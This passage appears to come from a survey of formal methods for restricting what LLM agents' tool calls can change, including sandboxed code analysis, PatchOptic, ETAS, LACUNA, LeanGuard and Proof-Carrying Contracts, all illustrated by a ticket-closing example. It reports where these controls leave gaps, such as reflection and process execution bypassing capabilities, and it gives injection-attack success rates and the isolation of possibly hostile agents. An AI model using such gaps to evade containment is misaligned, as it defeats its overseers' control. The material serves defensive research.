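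In their example, a tool's description says only that it writes text to a file, but the tool also sends usage statistics, including the text's length, to a remote server. The synopsis shows this because it has one entry for each way an argument can affect the outside world: the path can affect what the tool writes to disk, and the text can affect both what it writes and what it sends over the network. A company with secret code can refuse the call because of the network entry. A missing entry works as a frame condition, since a tool without a network effect in its synopsis sends nothing over the network. Another tool on the same server only drafts a plan and has no outside effects, so any policy can allow it. Predicting what arbitrary programs will do is undecidable, but the analysis can still support these guarantees because it may list effects that never occur, as long as it omits none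 that can.

A synopsis is too coarse for most frame conditions. The tool receives the file's path as an argument, so the analysis has to assume that the tool can write anywhere. Adam and colleagues therefore ask the developer to wrap each write in a small sandbox, which compares the actual path with the rules for that particular call and blocks the write if the path is outside the permitted folder. A developer might forget a wrapper or alter the rules before they reach it, so a second analysis checks for both mistakes. The agent's side also needs evidence that the server is running the code that was analysed, and for this Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program is running.

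They tested a prototype on one real server for coding agents, written in Rust. Each of three scenarios had an acceptable version and a harmful one. Combining analysis with sandboxes allowed all the acceptable versions and blocked all the harmful ones. Analysis alone blocked every harmful version, but it also blocked one acceptable version because it could not determine where the files would go. A single sandbox with fixed rules around the whole server stopped only one of the three harmful versions. Six cases on one server show that the method can work, but not how often it would fail. Such analysis is also easier in Rust than in Python or JavaScript, which many agent tools are written in.

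The analysis stops where the tool's code calls a database, a shell command or a web service. For shell commands, the prototype keeps all file writes temporary and checks them when the command ends. For web requests, it can only filter by domain name, and Adam and colleagues note that reading a social media post and publishing one may involve the same domain. If `close_ticket` only forwards a request to the tracker's web service, its synopsis contains a network write to the tracker's domain, and a tool that deletes every ticket would have the same synopsis.

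### Declaring where an update may write

In PatchOptic, the agent proposes a change and trusted software applies it. Bai and Cai (2026), in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, designed the system for agents that share one document in JSON, a common text format for nested data. For each step of the work, a developer declares three regions of the document:

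- R, the read region, contains what the step may read.
- W, the write region, contains what the step may change.
- P, the patch-source region, contains the values that the update itself may use while the software applies it. P must lie within R.

These regions make up the step's footprint. The model receives only the part of the document in R and returns a list of operations, such as "replace the value at /tickets/T1/status". The software accepts the list only if every target is in W and every source is in P. It also checks other rules, such as the order of the steps. If any check fails, the document stays as it was. Moving a value counts as writing to its original location, because the move removes it from there.

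The patch-source region is needed because an update can copy a value that the model has never seen, such as a secret key, into a public field that the step is allowed to change. Bai and Cai submitted nine updates that drew on hidden fields. PatchOptic rejected all nine, while a system that checked only the order of steps and the write targets accepted eight.

The update lists its own changes, and the software that checks the list also carries it out. After any accepted update, everything outside W is therefore the same as before, provided that nothing else writes to the document. This guarantee is unusually direct because it covers the store itself rather than a model of it.

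Footprints also show when two steps, A and B, can run in either order. The test has three conditions:

W_A ⊥ W_B, R_A ⊥ W_B and R_B ⊥ W_A

S ⊥ T means that no location in S equals, contains or lies inside a location in T, so a step that writes /user conflicts with one that writes /user/name. Two steps may read the same location, which basic separation logic does not allow. Testing N steps takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, and if they all succeed, all N! orders give the same final document. For ten steps, 45 comparisons cover 3,628,800 orders. The proof assumes, among other things, that each step runs once, always responds the same way to the same input, and has no outside effects beyond its declared writes.

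Arrays need special treatment. Suppose the document stores the tickets as the array [T1, T2, T3], with positions counted from 0. Step A removes the ticket at position 0. Step B closes the ticket at position 1, which is meant to be T2. The steps are not independent, even though the paths /tickets/0 and /tickets/1/status do not overlap. If B runs first, it closes T2. If A runs first, the array becomes [T2, T3], and B closes T3.

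Adding or removing an element can change which ticket each later position refers to, so Bai and Cai count either as writing the whole array. A's write region then includes /tickets, which contains /tickets/1/status, and the test correctly fails. Storing each ticket under a fixed key, such as /tickets/T1, would avoid the problem.

Regions that depend on the data are harder to check because another step could change them. For example, linking T3 to T1 would enlarge the region "T1 and its duplicates". PatchOptic does not certify steps whose regions depend on the data in this way. It can run two steps in both orders on the current document and compare the results, but the finding holds only for that document.

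Bai and Cai tested the system on 46 cases from six fields, including finance and medicine. When GPT-5-mini proposed the updates, systems that did not check the order of steps and the write region accepted an average of 2.2 to 3.1 forbidden updates per round of 46. Systems that checked both accepted none. This is unsurprising, since the same checks determined which updates counted as forbidden. Bai and Cai leave database updates, file edits and tool calls to future work.

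### Restricting what the agent's code can reach

Some agents write short programs that call several tools, instead of requesting one call at a time. A compiler can then check each program before it runs. In ETAS, the language by Tan and colleagues in which a compiler checks approval rules, a function's type also lists the outside operations the function may carry out. The type of a code reviewer that should only read the repository lists only `Repo.read`. If someone adds a write to the reviewer's code, the compiler rejects the code.

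Tan and colleagues prove that a program carries out only the outside operations in its list, assuming every such operation goes through the language's own interface. If the list has no operation for sending mail, it is therefore a proved frame condition that the program will never directly send an email. But the list names operations rather than records, so closing ticket T1 and closing ticket T3 have the same entry. A separate check at run time can examine the actual ticket. In a small test, the compiler accepted both valid programs and rejected all four faulty ones.

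Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, add a similar restriction to Scala. A developer leaves a gap in a program and describes in plain language what should go there. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes the missing code, and the Scala compiler checks it before it runs. An optional setting represents permission to use a file or a network connection as a value called a capability. The new code can use only the capabilities available at the gap, so if there is no network capability, code that tries to send data does not compile.

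Two features of Scala would let code get around this. Reflection finds parts of a running program by name, and process execution starts programs outside Scala's control. Zhao and colleagues recommend a safe mode that forbids both.

LACUNA's compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole, so rejected code changes nothing. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, and the balance stays at 100. ToolGate, by contrast, may discard a call's result after the call has changed something. Code that compiles in LACUNA can still fail partway through, and the compiler does not undo the changes the code made before failing.

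The implementation behaved correctly on about 400 small test programs. Zhao and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in tool results. These attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 949 with o4-mini. Some attacks can succeed because a manipulated model may misuse a capability that its task needs. On tau2-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved fewer tasks with LACUNA (76.0%) than with ordinary tool calls (90.0%), although the abstract describes the two as on par.

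A developer could make a capability very narrow, for example by letting the code close only ticket T1. The model then couldn't request that T3 be closed, whether by mistake or because of an attack. The tracker would still close T2, because both languages control only what the agent's program requests, not how the tracker handles the request.

### Proving that the policy allows a call

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks each tool call against a policy before the call reaches the tool. They write the policy in Lean, a language for programs and computer-checkable proofs. The software combines facts from the backend, such as who owns an order, with a record of earlier events. If data it needs are missing, it refuses the call. The researchers prove that the software's decision always matches the policy's formal meaning, so it never allows a call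 that breaks a rule.

The system also partly handles facts that change between a check and a call. It ties a customer's confirmation to a fingerprint of the relevant backend state, so the confirmation becomes invalid if that state changes.

LeanGuard's proof covers only the decision to allow the call, not what the tool does next. For example, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that tau2-bench's `cancel_reservation` never releases the seats. The proof that an agent may cancel a reservation would be equally valid whether the tool released the seats, kept them or deleted someone else's booking.

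On tau2-bench, five Qwen models made at least 33 state-changing calls that the policy forbids without LeanGuard, and none with it. When LeanGuard also gave the agent reasons for its refusals, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without LeanGuard, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The policy for DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, also takes effects into account. People reviewed contracts for 199 tools, and each contract lists what a call does to the resources involved. The agent needs explicit permission for every listed effect. The software refuses any call whose effects it cannot work out. It refused 5,792 calls for this reason, almost half of them general shell commands.

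The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because the agents had permission to read but not to write. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require writing, the success rate on ordinary tasks hardly changed, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

### Proving that a call keeps an agreement

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to supply a proof with each tool call. The people involved first agree on a condition that must always hold, such as a total budget of 2,000 euros for a trip. The agent can reach its tools only through a program called the Airlock. Before running a call, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove and refuses the call if the proof is missing or wrong.

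The statement relies on a model D of each tool. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, could bring the system to state s′, either during the call or at its end. Let v be what the agent can see. Leaving aside some details about timing, the agent has to prove:

for every state s that looks like v and satisfies C,

∃s′ D(i, s, s′) and ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The call must therefore keep C in every state that the agent cannot rule out, whichever of the modelled outcomes occurs. The first half requires the model to allow at least one outcome, because otherwise a call that the model did not cover would pass automatically.

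The model contains the frame conditions. For a tool that sends document d to recipient r while nothing else is sending messages, Ciliberto and colleagues give this model:

Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′) ⊆ Sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)}

Sent(s) is the set of documents already sent, each paired with its recipient. The first inclusion means that the call removes nothing from this record. The second is a frame condition requiring that the call disclose nothing except d, and to nobody except r.

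Two theorems follow, and the difference between them matters for unchanged state. Under the first, C holds for the state as the tools report it, at every moment while the agreement is in force, whatever the agent tries to do. This requires a sound proof checker, a correctly working Airlock, and **coverage**, which means that D must include every state the real tool can bring about and any changes other people make during the call.

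The second theorem extends the guarantee to the world under two more assumptions. **Fidelity** means that the reported state remains a true description of the world. **Adequacy** means that whenever a true description satisfies C, the world is safe in the sense the people involved intended. For example, if C keeps the recorded total below a budget of 2,000 euros, the customer is protected only if the real charges never exceed the recorded ones.

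None of this requires trusting the agent, as long as it is isolated and can act only through the Airlock. If it had its own access to a mailbox, D would have to include everything this particular agent might do there. With isolation, people can justify the assumptions once and rely on them for any agent, even a hostile one. Ciliberto and colleagues have also formalised the system in Lean. The contributions they list are theorems and designs, not experiments.

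| Method | What the guarantee is about | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Code analysis with sandboxes | the tool's own code | the services that the code calls |
| PatchOptic | the stored document itself | the declared regions, and that nothing else writes to the document |
| ETAS and LACUNA | what the agent's program requests | what the receiving software does |
| LeanGuard | the decision to allow a call | the facts from the backend, the tool contracts and the tool |
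| Proof-Carrying Contracts, first theorem | the state as the tools report it | coverage |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts, second theorem | the world | coverage, fidelity and adequacy |

### Closing a ticket under each method

Suppose another company runs the ticket tracker, and `close_ticket` only sends it a request. Code analysis finds a network write, and ETAS finds one operation that closes a ticket. LeanGuard and the Airlock use a contract or model written from the tracker's documentation. If the documentation mentions neither duplicates nor emails, all of these methods can allow the call without detecting a problem. PatchOptic could manage only a local copy of the tracker, in which T2 would still be open after the real T2 had closed.

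The methods work better if the builder owns the tracker's code and can rebuild the tracker around them. The table assumes the call should change only T1's status.

| Method | Would it catch the closing of T2? | Would it catch the change to the counter? | Would it catch the email to Lena? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code analysis with sandboxes | no, because closing T2 is the same kind of write as closing T1 | no, for the same reason | yes, as a network write |
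| PatchOptic | yes, because T2's status is outside W | yes, if the document stores the counter | no, because sending it does not change the document |
| ETAS or LACUNA | only with a run-time check or a capability limited to T1 | yes, if changing it needs a separate operation or capability | yes, if the tracker's own code has to use a mail operation or capability |
| LeanGuard | only if the contract lists it | only if the contract lists it | only if the contract lists it |
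| Proof-Carrying Contracts | only if the model includes it | only if the model includes it | only if the model includes it |

PatchOptic would reject the whole update, so T1 would stay open too until the developer added T2 to the write region. Similarly, if a rule required the counter to equal the number of open tickets, PatchOptic would reject an update that closed T1 but left the counter at three, and the developer would have to declare the counter as well. The checks thus help the developer complete the declaration, but only for things stored in the document.

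With Proof-Carrying Contracts, T2 and the email expose different faults. Suppose the model allows only T1 to change, and C requires T2 to stay open. The agent can then correctly prove that closing T1 preserves C. But when the call runs, the tracker shows T2 as closed. The model does not include that state, so coverage has failed.

The email may not appear in the reported state at all. If the Airlock records only messages that the agent sends with its own mail tool, the call leaves the record unchanged. Coverage still holds for the record, but fidelity fails because the record omits a message that was sent. Adding more outcomes to the model would not help unless the record also included the tracker's emails. If the model and the record both included them, and C permitted messages only to approved recipients, the agent would have to prove that Lena is approved. It could not, so the Airlock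 would refuse the call before any email went out.

The email also shows a limit of all these methods. Even a builder who owns the tracker usually sends mail through someone else's server, and any frame condition beyond that point is an assumption about that server. Adam and colleagues suggest that web services could one day come with contracts similar to their synopses. An agent's owner could then rely on the contract, but still could not check it against the service's code.

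A builder can sometimes narrow the assumption. If the tracker lets its owner turn off automatic emails, the agent could notify the watchers with a separate mail tool. LeanGuard or the Airlock could then check each email as a tool call. The builder would still have to trust the tracker's setting, but could test it by closing a few items and checking whether a mailbox receives any automatic emails.

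### Showing that the model is complete

These methods work best on a small, closed store that its builder fully understands. Suppose a company keeps its tickets in one document, has no automatic rules, and lets only PatchOptic write to it. An accepted update to T1 then leaves T3 unchanged, however badly the agent behaves. Nobody has to estimate from test calls how often side effects occur, or predict what a program will do. The builder also decides what each operation reads, so they can design the operations to meet the frame rule's conditions.

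For anything larger, a serious objection is that this replaces one hard task, showing that the tool changes nothing else, with another, showing that the model of the tool is complete. A developer who left duplicates out of the one-line specification because they had never heard of the rule will leave them out of a formal model too. The proof will then be correct, but its conclusion about T2 will be false, just as with Reiter's successor state axioms.

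The researchers largely accept this. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not detect omissions in the formal policy. Bai and Cai note that PatchOptic will enforce a declaration whether or not it is correct. Ciliberto and colleagues repeat an older observation that a proof connects a system to a model of it but cannot connect that model to the world.

One reply, from Ciliberto and colleagues, is that a model need not be exact. It can include outcomes that never occur, so an author who is unsure whether an outcome is possible can include it. But this caution makes the model less useful. If the model of `close_ticket` allows any ticket to change, it covers the duplicates, but the agent can no longer prove that T3 stays open. An agreement that required T3 to stay open would then prevent the agent from closing any ticket.

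LeanGuard refuses calls whose effects it cannot determine. This works for a shell command, which is obviously open-ended, but it would not help with `close_ticket`, because a contract that lists one closed ticket looks complete.

A more convincing reply is that a model can be reused. Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging tools, models and their guarantees as modules, and recording who is responsible for each remaining assumption. Many companies use the same tracker, so they could share one carefully written model, and a gap found by one company could be fixed for all of them. The model would also have to include each company's own automatic rules.

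State diffs could help find the gaps. After each call in a test copy of the tracker, the developer can compare the actual changes with those the model allows. But only a test on a ticket with a duplicate would reveal the missing rule.
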